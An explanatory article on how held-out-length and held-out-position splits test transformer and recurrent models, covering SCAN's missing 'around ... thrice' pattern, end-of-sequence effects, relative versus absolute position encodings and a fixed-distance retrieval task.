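# Testing generalisation to longer inputs and unseen positions: what held-out-length and held-out-position splits show

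## What these tests hold out and how their scores are read

Length generalisation is the ability of a trained model to handle sequences longer than any in its training data. Researchers mostly study it on symbolic benchmarks, in which a program generates input–output pairs from an explicit rule, such as a small grammar or the addition of two numbers. SCAN, from 2018, pairs commands such as "jump twice" with action sequences such as JUMP JUMP. COGS, from 2020, pairs English sentences with logical formulas. Because the rule determines every answer, researchers can produce examples of almost any length and check the outputs automatically.

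The interest in longer inputs comes from the linguistic idea of productivity. *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) traces this idea through Noam Chomsky back to Wilhelm von Humboldt, for whom language "makes infinite use of finite means". A speaker stores a finite vocabulary and grammar, yet there seems to be no longest sentence. Hupkes and colleagues concede that nobody can prove this of a natural language, because no speaker can finish an infinite sentence, but an artificial language can be designed to have no longest sentence. A grammar that can apply a rule inside the result of the same rule covers unboundedly many cases, so a model that had acquired such a grammar should handle cases longer than its training examples.

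The usual way to evaluate a model is to shuffle the examples, train on some and test on the rest. This is an in-distribution test, because the test examples are new but come from the same distribution as the training examples. A length split instead divides the examples at a length cutoff, so that every test sequence is longer than every training sequence. For example, in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) trained models on lists, sums and similar problems of up to 20 elements, tested them on problems of up to 40, and scored the lengths on either side of the cutoff separately. A position split keeps some item, phrase or operation out of certain positions in training and puts it in those positions at test.

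In-distribution scores cannot replace these tests. In *The Devil is in the Detail*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) compared transformers that all scored close to 100% in distribution but scored very differently on longer or otherwise unfamiliar test sets. The in-distribution test is still useful as a control, because a model that fails it has problems that length did not cause.

These tests usually use exact match scoring, which counts an output as correct only if every token is correct. A forty-token output with one wrong token scores zero, the same as one with all forty wrong.

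### How a transformer produces a sequence

Most of the models in these studies are transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models. Some of the older ones are recurrent networks, which carry a running summary from one token (a unit of the sequence, such as a word, digit or bracket) to the next. A transformer turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers adjusted during training. In each layer, an operation called attention compares the numbers at one position with those at other positions, scores each pair, and mixes in more from the positions with higher scores. The model uses the result at the last position to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In the simplest procedure, it then outputs the most likely token.

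After the model picks a token, it runs again with that token attached. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) writes one step as *x*ₜ₊₁ = *x*ₜ ‖ *f*(*x*ₜ), where *x*ₜ is the sequence so far, *f* picks the next token and ‖ attaches it. This loop never changes earlier tokens, so a wrong one stays in the sequence and every later step works from it.

Generation stops when the model outputs the end-of-sequence token, which it predicts in the same way as any other token. So a model can put the right symbols in the right order and still fail by stopping too early or running on. Oracle length evaluation separates these stopping errors from errors in content. The researcher ignores the model's end-of-sequence token, cuts the output at the correct length and judges only the content.

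Attention scores compare content. In a transformer where every token can attend to every other, they carry no information about word order, so a position encoding supplies it. An absolute encoding assigns a vector to each position index (a token's place, counted from the start) and adds it to the token's embedding. Learned absolute encodings store these vectors in a table with a fixed number of rows. GPT-2 and BERT, two early language models, use learned encodings, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) points out that rows beyond the training lengths never enter the training objective, so their values remain unrelated to the task. The original transformer computed its vectors from sine and cosine waves, which at least yields a vector for any index.

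Relative encodings use the distance between two tokens. T5, a Google language model, adds a learned number to the attention score for each range of distances, with a single number for all distances of 128 or more. ALiBi, a simpler scheme, subtracts a penalty proportional to the distance. Rotary encoding, used in the Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, rotates the two vectors being compared by angles proportional to their positions, so position affects the score only through the distance between them. Longer sequences still contain longer distances, and *Periodic and Harmonic Periodic RoPE for Length Extrapolation in LLMs* (2026) notes that rotary models generalise reliably only to distances that occurred in training.

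A transformer can also work without any position encoding, provided each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. Kazemnejad and colleagues prove that such a model can still compute position. An attention head can average, over the *t* tokens so far, a value that is 1 for the first token and 0 for the rest. The result is 1/*t*, from which later computation can recover *t*. In their experiments, models without an encoding did as well as or better than models with T5's scheme on longer inputs, while rotary models did poorly.

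### What a split can hold out

"Longer" covers several different properties, and position splits add some that have nothing to do with length.

| Held-out property | What happens at test |
|---|---|
| Input length | A list of 8 items arrives after training on lists of up to 5. |
| Output length | A short instruction, such as "write A forty times", calls for more output than any training example. |
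| Recursion depth | Phrases nest deeper: "the cat on the mat in the house" after training on "the cat on the mat". |
| Number of steps | The answer takes twelve successive operations, where training examples took six at most. |
| Position index | A familiar token stands at place 30, and training sequences ended at place 20. |
| Grammatical position | A noun that was always an object in training turns up as a subject. |
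| Variable index | The output formula has to name an entity *x*₃₁, and training formulas never went past *x*₂₀. |
| Separator | The commas or brackets that mark boundaries come in new places, in greater number or as a different symbol. |

A single split often holds out several of these at once. In COGS, a variable's index is its word's position in the sentence, so nesting a sentence to a new depth also makes it longer and introduces new indices.

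Researchers can separate some of these factors if their data generator allows it. Yang and colleagues trained transformers to evaluate arithmetic expressions made of functions that call other functions, and had the models write out a full trace of every call and returned value. They measured the length of the trace rather than the written expression, because a short expression that keeps calling itself can produce a very long computation. One split held out traces of more than 595 tokens, and another held out computations with more than ten levels of nested calls. On the length split, a model that could attend to the whole trace scored at least 99.6% on new examples below the cutoff, 79.0% just above it, and 24.5% on traces between 1.25 and 1.5 times the cutoff. On the depth split, the decline was more gradual. Deeper computations presumably tend to have longer traces too, so the splits don't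 fully separate depth from length. Even so, "the model does not generalise" would describe either result poorly without stating what the split held out.

### A small example: reversing a list

Suppose a transformer learns to reverse lists of digits. Each training sequence consists of a start marker, a list of up to five digits, a bar as separator, the same digits in reverse, and an end-of-sequence token. The test lists have eight digits. The rule is the same, and the only intended difference is that the lists are longer.

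The first change is in the position indices. With five digits the model processes twelve tokens before it has to stop, and with eight it processes eighteen, so indices 13 to 18 are new. Indices 7, 8 and 9 now hold digits of the input list, whereas in training they held only the separator or part of the output. The separator moves to index 10, but in training it was never beyond index 7.

Relative encodings have the same problem. When the model is about to produce the first output digit, the digit it must copy is one place behind the latest token. For the second output digit it is three places back, for the fifth nine, and for the eighth fifteen. In training, the model never had to copy a digit from eleven, thirteen or fifteen places back.

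In the test, the end-of-sequence token also has to come later, after eight output digits. In training it never came after more than five, so a procedure that always stops by the fifth digit fits every training example.

Longer lists are also more likely to repeat a digit. If the digits are random, about 70% of five-digit lists contain a repeat, and about 98% of eight-digit lists do. This matters because one natural way for a transformer to reverse a list is to find in the input the digit it has just written, then copy whatever comes before it. For 4 7 2 this gives 2, then 7, then 4, and the start marker before the 4 shows that the list is finished. The method fails for 4 7 4 2 because, after writing a 4, the model finds two 4s in the input, with a different symbol before each.

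Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Born a Transformer*, ran nearly this comparison with a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. They trained it to reverse sequences of up to 100 tokens and tested it on sequences of 101 to 200. During training they shifted the position indices of each example by a random amount, so that training covered every index used in the test. At the new lengths, the model reversed sequences without repeated tokens perfectly but was less accurate on sequences with repeats. Untrained indices cannot explain this difference, because the shift removed them from both conditions. The result covers only training runs whose loss went to zero, meaning the models had fully fitted the short sequences. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) reports the same contrast for copying a list forwards.

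Longer inputs also reduce coverage, the extent to which the training data contain each part in each position and combination that the test uses. A training set of ordinary size could include most of the 111,110 digit lists of one to five items, but only a small fraction of the hundred million lists of eight.

Finally, the model has more chances to make a mistake, because it must get eight digits right instead of five and still stop in the right place.

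### How exact match falls with length

If each output token is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, an output of *n* tokens is entirely right with probability *p*ⁿ. For *p* = 0.99, that probability is 0.90 at 10 tokens, 0.82 at 20, 0.61 at 50 and 0.37 at 100. This model's score falls by a third between 10 and 50 tokens, even though it is equally accurate at every step.

For the list example, the effect is small. Five digits and the stop token make six tokens, which gives a score of 0.94, while eight digits and the stop token make nine, which gives 0.91. If the measured score fell from 0.94 to 0.10, the accuracy per token would have to be about 0.77 at the new length. A constant error rate per token cannot explain that drop, so the individual steps must have become less accurate.

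The independence assumption is convenient but not very accurate. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) measured how the accuracy of three large language models declines with length on eight tasks, including list reversal, and report that *p*ⁿ fits the data badly. In their account, small errors in attention add up over the context and produce a wrong token when their total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate *r* and the number *q* of directions in which the output can plausibly go wrong. For *q* = 2 it reduces to 1 − exp(−1/(*rc*²)), where *c* is the length of the list. With *r* = 0.0005, the predicted accuracy is practically 1 at 10 items, 0.55 at 50 and 0.18 at 100.

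On a graph, the steep fall in score looks like a model that can reverse short lists and suddenly cannot reverse long ones, but only the accumulated noise in the formula changes with length. The curve matched all three models well on list reversal, except that it predicted too high a score for one of them on short lists. This fit does not establish that accumulated noise causes the fall, but it does mean that a steep fall alone is weak evidence that a model has switched from one procedure to another.

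### What a drop and a pass are supposed to prove

Researchers need a premise beyond the score to infer from accuracy on held-out lengths or positions whether a model learned the rule. They conclude that it did when accuracy stays high and that it did not when accuracy drops.

Concluding from a drop in score that a model has not learned the rule requires assuming that a model which had learned it would have kept its score on this split. For the eight-digit lists, this means assuming that the new indices, new distances, later stop, extra repeats and extra steps would not have harmed such a model. Sometimes an experiment can support this assumption, as the shifted indices did for one of these changes. Without a control, the drop shows that the learned procedure (the computation the trained model actually carries out) departs from the rule somewhere on the longer inputs, but not where. Stopping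 in the right place is arguably part of reversing a list, but a model that fails only at that has still learned to put the items in reverse order.

To conclude from a failed test that this kind of model cannot learn the rule, we also need training data that singled the rule out. Yang and colleagues give a small example in which the data do not. The task is to accept strings made of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s, and the training set contains every string of 0s and 1s up to length four. Only 01 and 0011 qualify. A model that accepts only those two strings makes no mistakes in training but fails on every longer string it should accept. It has not learned the rule, but the data fit the rule and the two-item list equally well, so the choice between them depended on whatever preference the learner already had. Hupkes and colleagues make a similar point about natural text,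 where a negative result may reflect a lack of signal in the data. They add that a failure concerns one trained model in one case. Training again from a different random starting point, or seed, may produce a different procedure.

Inferring from a pass that a model has learned the intended procedure assumes that no other procedure available to the model would also have passed. Hupkes and colleagues describe this as the usual assumption behind artificial benchmarks, that only a model that has interpreted the training data compositionally, building the answer from the parts and their arrangement, can find the right answers on the test set. The look-up procedure for reversing lists shows how this assumption can fail. It is right at every length on lists without repeats, so it would get a perfect score on a length split made of such lists, but it could fail at the first repeated digit.

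A pass also applies only to the lengths tested. Yang and colleagues tested a second kind of model, which works on each function call in a fresh context and returns only the answer. It scored 99.6% on traces between 1.5 and 2 times the training cutoff, so a test that ended there would have counted as a pass. On traces beyond five times the cutoff, where some of the single calls were longer than any in training, it scored 76.4%.

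In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) study how long sequences must be to rule out every rival rule. They work with C-RASP, a small programming language built on counting whose programs correspond closely to transformers. They look for a length such that any two different programs up to a given size disagree on some string no longer than that. For programs of depth two or more, they prove that no algorithm can compute such a length from the size, and the result carries over to transformers with two or more layers. If the transformer computes with fixed precision, as real hardware does, a sufficient length can be computed, but in the worst case it grows exponentially with the size of the program. These results are worst cases over all programs, and particular rules can need much shorter strings. For a depth-one program that decides whether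 a string has more *a*'s than *b*'s, strings of a length quadratic in the largest constant in the program are enough.

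## SCAN: longer action sequences, a missing command pattern and the decision to stop

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN to test whether a neural network that has learned the parts of a command can carry out a new combination of them. For example, the correct output for "jump twice and turn left" is JUMP JUMP LTURN. The paper appeared at a conference in 2018, the year usually given for the benchmark.

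A command has one or two parts. Each part is a core phrase, such as "walk" or "walk around left", either alone or followed by "twice" or "thrice". When "and" joins two parts, their actions follow the order of the parts, while "after" puts the second part's actions first. The table lists the core phrases for one verb and one direction, with the number of actions each takes.

| Core phrase | Actions | Once | Twice | Thrice |
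|---|---|---|---|---|
| walk | WALK | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| turn left | LTURN | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| walk left | LTURN WALK | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| turn opposite left | LTURN LTURN | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| walk opposite left | LTURN LTURN WALK | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| turn around left | LTURN, four times | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| walk around left | LTURN WALK, four times | 8 | 16 | 24 |

With four verbs (walk, look, run and jump) and two directions, there are 34 core phrases. Each can occur once, twice or three times, which makes 102 possible parts and 102 + 2 × 102² = 20,910 commands. The grammar has no recursion, so length is limited to nine words for a command and 48 actions for an output.

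Lake and Baroni trained pairs of recurrent networks, one to read the command and one to write the actions. Most were LSTMs or GRUs, two designs with learned gates that control what the network's running summary keeps. They tried 180 configurations and trained each with five random seeds. When they divided the commands at random, the best configuration got 99.8% of the test commands right. For the length split, they trained on all 16,990 commands with outputs of up to 22 actions and tested on the other 3,920, whose outputs have 24 to 48 actions. The best configuration on this split, a small GRU with attention, averaged 20.8%. The LSTM that did best across all their experiments scored 13.8%.

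They considered this a fair test because every word and modifier in the test commands also occurs in training. They thought the networks could not extract rules such as "x twice means x, then x again".

For almost every error, the network assigned a higher probability to its own output than to the correct one, so the decoder's search method did not cause these errors. Lake and Baroni also used oracle length evaluation, which takes the network's second most probable action whenever its first choice would end the output too early. This raised the LSTM's accuracy only from 13.8% to 23.6%, but the GRU's from 20.8% to 60.2%. Even then, the GRU's accuracy fell from 95.76% on commands with 24 actions to 22.8% on those with 48.

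### The pattern that the cutoff removes

As the last row of the table shows, the cutoff of 22 leaves the training set with no command in which "thrice" applies to a verb with "around". "Walk around left" takes eight actions, so "walk around left thrice" takes 8 × 3 = 24, which is over the limit even before "and" or "after" adds more. Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) pointed this out in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* and estimated that about 80% of the test set contains the missing pattern. An exact count from the grammar shows that 3,144 of the 3,920 test commands contain it and 776 (19.8%) do not.

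The training set contains all the neighbouring combinations, including "walk around left twice", "walk opposite left thrice" and "turn around left thrice", which needs only 12 actions. So most of the test set requires an unseen combination of known modifiers as well as a longer output, and only a fifth requires a longer output alone.

The missing command pattern could account for two original findings that look like effects of length. Lake and Baroni found that the LSTM's successes were almost all at the shortest test lengths, and they called the drop between 25 and 26 actions striking. The grammar generates 336 test commands with 24 actions, of which 328 lack the pattern, and 448 with 25 actions, of which 256 lack it. All 512 commands with 26 actions contain it.

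Lake and Baroni found that the LSTM was right only on commands of eight or nine words, and explained this by their similarity to the longest training examples, which have the same number of words. But all 776 test commands without the missing pattern also have eight or nine words, so a model that failed only on the pattern would also be right only on commands of those lengths. The LSTM must have failed on some commands without the pattern as well, since its accuracy was 13.8% and those commands make up 19.8% of the test set.

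Later work on other architectures points to the same gap. *Recursive Top-Down Production for Sentence Generation with Latent Trees* (2020) tested a model that builds its output as a tree and found that the model's accuracy on this split varied widely between runs. The authors suspect that the failed runs had not learned "a meaningful concept of thrice".

Researchers disagree about whether a test may hold out a combination in this way. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) discusses a definition of fairness that Geiger and colleagues proposed in 2019. Under this definition, a training set is fair if a learner that is essentially a look-up table, storing every pairing of a function with an argument that occurs in training, could build every test answer from those pairings. Moisio and colleagues find the definition too strict, and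 note that Geiger and colleagues present it at one point as sufficient for fairness and at another as a minimal requirement. Their example comes from COGS, but the definition would presumably also make SCAN's length split unfair, because "thrice" never takes "walk around left" as its argument in training.

The training data do also fit a wrong rule, that "thrice" means three times except after a verb with "around", where it means twice. The ordinary rule is simpler, though, and a learner that favours simple rules can find it. *Learning Compositional Rules via Neural Program Synthesis* (2020) describes a system that searches for a grammar that explains the examples, instead of writing the actions token by token, and it solves the length split completely. A transformer can also represent the ordinary rule. *ALTA* (2024) presents a program for SCAN that compiles into the weights of a transformer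 with 13 attention heads, although that transformer has extra memory tokens and does not generate its output one token at a time, so it is not quite the kind of model that people train on SCAN. Still, a failure on the missing pattern seems to reflect which rules networks tend to learn from these examples, and one could observe it without testing any long outputs.

### Changing the cutoff and removing the end token

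Newman and colleagues wanted to study the effect of length separately from that of the missing pattern, so they divided SCAN again at ten higher cutoffs, from 24 to 40. Raising the cutoff to 24 adds the eight bare commands of the type "walk around left thrice" to the training set. At 26 the training set has 712 commands with the pattern, and at 32 it has 2,440. The test set shrinks from 3,920 commands at cutoff 22 to 2,624 at 26 and 704 at 32. Only the longer commands remain, so scores at different cutoffs come from different test sets.

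They also varied how the models dealt with the end of a sequence, in three conditions:

- ordinary training with an end-of-sequence token, and ordinary scoring;
- the same training, but with oracle length evaluation, so that the model could not stop early;
- training on outputs that had no end-of-sequence token, again with oracle length evaluation.

The difference between the first two conditions measures the harm done by stopping in the wrong place. The third condition tests whether learning to predict the end also damages the rest of the output. A model trained this way never stops by itself, so it is useful only for diagnosis.

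The models were an LSTM without attention and a two-layer transformer with the sine and cosine position encoding. Each score is the median exact-match score over five runs.

| Model | Condition | Cutoff 22 | Cutoff 26 | Cutoff 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Ordinary | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| LSTM | Trained to stop, oracle length | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| LSTM | No end token, oracle length | 0.61 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
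| Transformer | Ordinary | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| Transformer | Trained to stop, oracle length | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Transformer | No end token, oracle length | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Most of the transformer's failures came from stopping at the wrong point. At cutoff 26, it got nothing right under ordinary scoring but got three quarters of the commands right when the length was supplied. At cutoff 40, where the test set contains only the 128 commands with 48 actions, the same trained transformers scored 0.00 under ordinary scoring and 0.97 with the length oracle. From the ordinary score alone, a reader would conclude that they had learned nothing useful about long commands.

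For the LSTM, by contrast, preventing early stopping at cutoff 22 raised the score only from 0.16 to 0.18, while training without an end token raised it to 0.61. When Newman and colleagues forced the LSTM trained with an end token to continue past its training lengths, it tended to repeat its last action or produce unrelated ones. The gap between the two kinds of training was smaller at cutoff 32, where the LSTM scored 1.00 when trained without an end token and 0.84 when trained with one.

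Re-splitting a data set like this is an easy control that researchers still use. In the arithmetic experiments in the previous section, Yang and colleagues repeated their length split at eight cutoffs, from 33 to 1,839 tokens.

### What the oracle gives away

In SCAN, oracle length evaluation does not judge content alone, as it is meant to, because the correct length also carries information about the content. The correct output for "walk around left thrice" is the pair LTURN WALK repeated twelve times. A model that has no count for "thrice" here and just keeps repeating the pair still gets full marks, because the oracle stops it after 24 actions.

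Newman and colleagues show an output in which this seems to happen. The command required "jump around right thrice" followed by "run around left thrice". The LSTM trained without an end token produced eight pairs of RTURN JUMP instead of twelve, as if the first part had said "twice". It then repeated LTURN RUN up to the 48th action.

The grammar makes it possible to work out how a model that always did this would score. At cutoff 22 it would be right on three groups of test commands:

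- the 776 without the missing pattern;
- the 1,512 in which the pattern occurs only at the end of the action sequence, where the oracle cuts off the repetition at the right place;
- another 96 in which the pattern comes first but the rest of the output repeats the same pair of actions, as in "walk around left thrice and walk left".

Together these are 2,384 of the 3,920 commands, or 60.8%. The share is 57.1% at cutoff 24 and 54.1% at cutoff 25. The LSTMs trained without an end token scored 0.61, 0.57 and 0.54 at the three cutoffs.

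Three matches to the second decimal are unlikely to be chance, although matching totals do not prove that the models got exactly these commands right. These LSTMs had therefore probably not learned the missing pattern at any of the three cutoffs, even though the training set at cutoff 25 has 200 examples of it. At cutoff 26 the repeating procedure would score 54% and the LSTMs scored 83%, so by then they had learned much more. Lake and Baroni's GRU also reached about 60% with the oracle, but it cannot have worked in exactly this way, because repetition alone gives the right answer for only one in eight of the commands with 48 actions and the GRU got 22.8% of them right.

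So the rise to about 60% at cutoff 22 is weak evidence that the models had learned the content and only stopped too soon. Results at higher cutoffs are better evidence, because the training data then include many examples of the command pattern.

### How learning to stop affects the hidden states

Newman and colleagues suggest why training with an end token would hurt the rest of the output. To predict the end, a network has to track its position in the output. If it does this by counting tokens from the start, its internal state at token 40 will be unlike any it reached in training, and computations that depend on that state may fail.

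They first examined this in a language of properly nested brackets of two kinds, with at most four, six or eight open at once. An LSTM reads a string and predicts the next bracket at each step. To predict a closing bracket, it has to remember the kind of the last bracket still open. The test strings were about ten times as long as the training strings. With a limit of four open brackets, training strings had 88 to 116 brackets and test strings had 950 to 1,050.

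The model can usually either open a new bracket or close an old one, so exact match makes no sense for this task. Newman and colleagues instead measured how often the model put more than 80% of its probability for closing brackets on the correct kind. They computed this rate separately for each distance between the opening and closing bracket, then averaged the rates. All models scored perfectly at the training lengths.

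| Nesting limit | Trained with end token | Trained without end token |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.96 |

The models without an end token still scored below 1.0, and Newman and colleagues suspected that the training strings contained another clue to length. Every string ended with all its brackets closed, so closing brackets became more likely towards the end. When the researchers cut a random number of brackets off the end of each training string, the score rose to 1.0 at all three limits.

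Newman and colleagues used principal component analysis to plot the hidden states along the two directions in which they varied most. The states formed clusters, one for each arrangement of open brackets. In the models trained with an end token, each cluster was stretched out, and the states moved from one end of it to the other as the string went on. Newman and colleagues call these stretched clusters length manifolds. On the long test strings, states collected at the ends of the clusters or fell outside them, and the model began to make errors in tracking open brackets. In the models trained without the end token, the clusters were stretched little or not at all.

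The models learned to link the end of a string to its position partly because the two were linked in the training data. A string in this language could end whenever all its brackets were closed, but the shortest training string at a limit of four had 88 brackets, so the end token never appeared earlier than that. A separate classifier, trained on the hidden states to recognise the points where a string could end, was 90 to 97% accurate on the long strings for models with the end token and 92 to 100% for those without. The hidden states of both therefore contained most of the information needed for a better stopping rule.

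The SCAN plots suggest a different failure. Once the end token became the most likely prediction, the LSTM's state entered one cluster and stayed there, even when the oracle forced the model to continue. Newman and colleagues call this cluster a length attractor. The LSTM without an end token had no such cluster, and its states kept moving between the regions for different actions.

This part of the explanation is less certain. The two plotted directions account for 67.52% of the variation in the bracket model with an end token, but less than 30% in either SCAN model. Both SCAN models also track position to some extent, because they need to count repetitions. In one plotted example with 48 actions, the state reached the attractor only at the 33rd action, well past the cutoff of 22, so the LSTM was not simply stopping at the longest training length. Comparing the scores of models that differ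 only in whether their training outputs had an end token provides stronger evidence.

In translation, by contrast, training without an end token did not consistently help. Newman and colleagues trained models to translate German sentences into English, with cutoffs of 10, 15 and 25 tokens, and scored them with BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation. They used the oracle to pick the length that gave the best score. On sentences beyond the cutoff, transformers trained without an end token scored 4.65, 11.65 and 17.39, against 4.87, 10.37 and 17.14 for those trained with one. Results for the LSTMs were just as inconsistent. The researchers had removed the final punctuation but suspect that real sentences contain subtler signs of length, which models could pick up whether or not they were trained with an end token.

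End tokens cause trouble outside symbolic tasks. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025) cites work on translation models that stop too early and on image-captioning models that stop too late after training on long captions.

### Relative positions and ordinary stopping

The transformers in Newman and colleagues' study used absolute position encoding. Csordás and colleagues suspected that this was the main reason the models stopped in the wrong place, and repeated the experiment with relative encoding. They trained every model with an end token and let it stop by itself. They also tested a universal transformer, which uses the same weights in every layer.

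Their models had three layers instead of two and fewer parameters overall, so they ran a version with absolute encoding as a control. In the table below, the second and third columns are counts from the SCAN grammar, and the rest are their scores, given as medians of five runs.

| Cutoff | Training commands with the pattern | Test commands without it | Transformer, absolute | Transformer, relative | Universal transformer, relative |
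|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0 | 19.8% | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 24 | 8 | 12.5% | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 25 | 200 | 6.1% | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| 26 | 712 | 7.3% | 0.29 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| 27 | 1,160 | 8.8% | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 3,016 | 0% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With relative encoding, the universal transformer was perfect from cutoff 26 and the standard one from 27, apart from a score of 0.94 at cutoff 32. After training on outputs of at most 26 or 27 actions, they could stop correctly after as many as 48. The control with absolute encoding never scored above 0.36 at any cutoff, so the extra layer did not explain the improvement. This is consistent with an earlier result in *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs*. Dessì and Baroni (2019) got close to 0% on the original split with a convolutional network, and attributed this to its learned position encoding, which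 did not work beyond the training lengths.

At cutoff 22, relative encoding raised the score only to 0.20. Csordás and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the missing pattern, and the counts closely fit this explanation. A model that handled every test command except those with the pattern would score 19.8% at cutoff 22 and 12.5% at cutoff 24, and both relative models scored 0.20 and 0.12. If the commands they got right were the ones without the pattern, all their errors came from the combination left out of training. They then had no difficulty with longer outputs as such, at least up to 32 actions, the longest output for commands without the pattern. The eight examples added at cutoff 24 made no visible difference.

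Models that have learned very different procedures can both score about 0.2 on the original split. Newman and colleagues' LSTM scored 0.16 and did not continue properly past its training lengths even when the oracle prevented it from stopping. The relative transformer scored 0.20, apparently by getting every example right that differed from the training data only in length. When the cutoff is moved to 27, the relative transformer reaches 1.00 but the LSTM only 0.72.

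The experiments do not establish how many examples of the pattern are enough. With 712 examples, the universal transformer succeeded every time, while the standard transformer with relative encoding averaged 0.72 with a standard deviation of 0.21, so its result depended heavily on the seed. The examples at cutoff 26 pair the pattern with at most two further actions, but the universal transformer also combined it with 24. Once it had learned the pattern, it could combine it freely with other actions, but without examples it did not build the pattern from "around" and "thrice".

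Researchers still report scores on the original cutoff. *Compositional Generalization Across Distributional Shifts with Sparse Tree Operations* (2024) reports 0.07 for a standard transformer and 0.19 for a universal transformer with relative encoding. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) report between 11.88% and 23.44% for two fine-tuned language models. Without a breakdown by command pattern, such scores do not show whether a model has trouble with length or with "around" and "thrice".

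The success of the relative models also limits the case against end tokens, because it shows that training to stop did damage in combination with certain architectures and need not do so in general. *PAR* (2026) gives a recent example, a model that repeats the same computation to keep track of five items as they change places. After training on up to 32 changes, it was 93.2% accurate at 512 changes when given the number of rounds to run, and 92.9% accurate when it used its own learned signal to stop. These figures are averages over six seeds with a wide spread. The signal ends a series of internal rounds, not an output sequence, but the model must still recognise the end at a length it never reached in training.

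### The same design in a grid world

Ruis, Andreas and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding*, built gSCAN, a version of SCAN in which commands refer to objects on a grid. The model receives a map and a command such as "walk to the small red circle", and must produce the actions that take an agent there. The number of actions depends on both the command and the map.

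Ruis and colleagues made a length split in which every possible command occurred in training. They trained on examples with up to 15 actions and tested on examples with up to 47. Their LSTM-based model got 94.98% of new examples right within the training lengths and 2.10% beyond them. Its accuracy was 19.32% at 16 actions, 1.71% at 17, and less than 1% from 18 onwards.

A missing command pattern cannot explain this fall, but the maps do change between training and test. For a plain "walk to" command, more actions mean a target farther away, so the longer test examples also contain distances that the model never had to cover with that command in training.

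*Recursive Decoding* (Setzler, Howland and Phillips, 2022) examined the errors of the same kind of model. In 72% of the long examples, the model's output had the correct overall structure, such as walking, turning and walking again, and in 80% it sent the agent in the right direction. Most of the wrong outputs had too few actions of some kind, such as three steps before the turn where the route needed four. This is a different mistake from ending the whole sequence early.

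They then changed the procedure so the model no longer had to keep count. After each action, they moved the agent on the map and gave the model the updated map before it chose the next action. Accuracy on the length split rose from 2.10% to 84.42%.

Setzler and colleagues also trained small networks to predict the number of the current step from the model's hidden state. Their predictions were within one step of the correct number 99.54% of the time for the original model, but only 22.43% of the time for the model with updated maps. In the original model, states beyond step 15 clustered in a small region away from most earlier states, much like the attractor Newman and colleagues had described in SCAN. With updated maps, late and early states overlapped.

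This supports the view that the model fails at new lengths because it has to count steps from the start. But besides removing the need to count, the updated map shows where the agent is, which the original model had to work out from its own past actions. The 84.42% was therefore achieved on an easier task, in which the model repeatedly chooses one good next step.

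## Retrieval at a fixed distance: position indices that training never reached

On SCAN, transformers with relative position encoding stopped correctly at lengths where transformers with absolute encoding failed. The reason is hard to isolate on SCAN because its longer commands also introduce a new command pattern and later stopping points. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, by Singh, Mishra and Raut, uses a much smaller task. The model reads a sequence of random symbols and outputs the one *K* places before the last. For the sequence 7 4 9 2 5 and *K* = 2, the answer is 9.

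The output is a single symbol, so errors cannot accumulate and the model doesn't have to predict where the output ends. The input has no grammar, so any symbol can occur anywhere. A longer sequence changes only the position indices, the distances between tokens and the number of tokens over which attention is distributed.

Singh and colleagues trained one-layer, single-head transformers on sequences of 8 to 16 symbols and tested them on sequences of up to 48. For *K* = 1, averaged over eight seeds, the rotary model's accuracy fell slowly from 1.00 at 12 symbols to 0.83 at 48. The model with a learned absolute encoding scored 1.00 within the training range and about 0.07 beyond it, where guessing among the 20 different symbols would give 0.05.

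### Why a learned absolute encoding fails

Let *x*ₜ be the embedding of the token at index *t*, and *p*ₜ the learned vector for that index. Indices start at 0, so the last token of a sequence of length *L* has index *n* = *L* − 1. The attention score between the last token and the token at *t* is proportional to

(*x*ₙ + *p*ₙ)ᵀ *W* (*x*ₜ + *p*ₜ),

where *W* is a learned matrix. Multiplied out, this has four terms. The symbols are random and carry no information about where the answer is, so the head has to rely on the one term that depends on both places, *p*ₙᵀ*Wp*ₜ. Training has to make this term largest at *t* = *n* − *K*.

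For *K* = 2, the failure on longer sequences follows in four steps:

1. Training sequences have at most 16 tokens, so they use only indices 0 to 15.
2. A vector such as *p*₁₉ therefore never enters the computation during training. Changing it would not change the loss, so its gradient is exactly zero.
3. Each training step replaces it with (1 − *ηλ*)*p*₁₉, where *η* is the learning rate and *λ* is the weight decay, a setting that shrinks parameters a little at every step. If *λ* is zero, the vector keeps its random starting value. Otherwise it shrinks towards zero.
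4. In a test sequence of 20 tokens, the last token is at index 19 and the answer at index 17. Both vectors are either random or close to zero, so *p*₁₉ᵀ*Wp*₁₇ contains nothing about the task.

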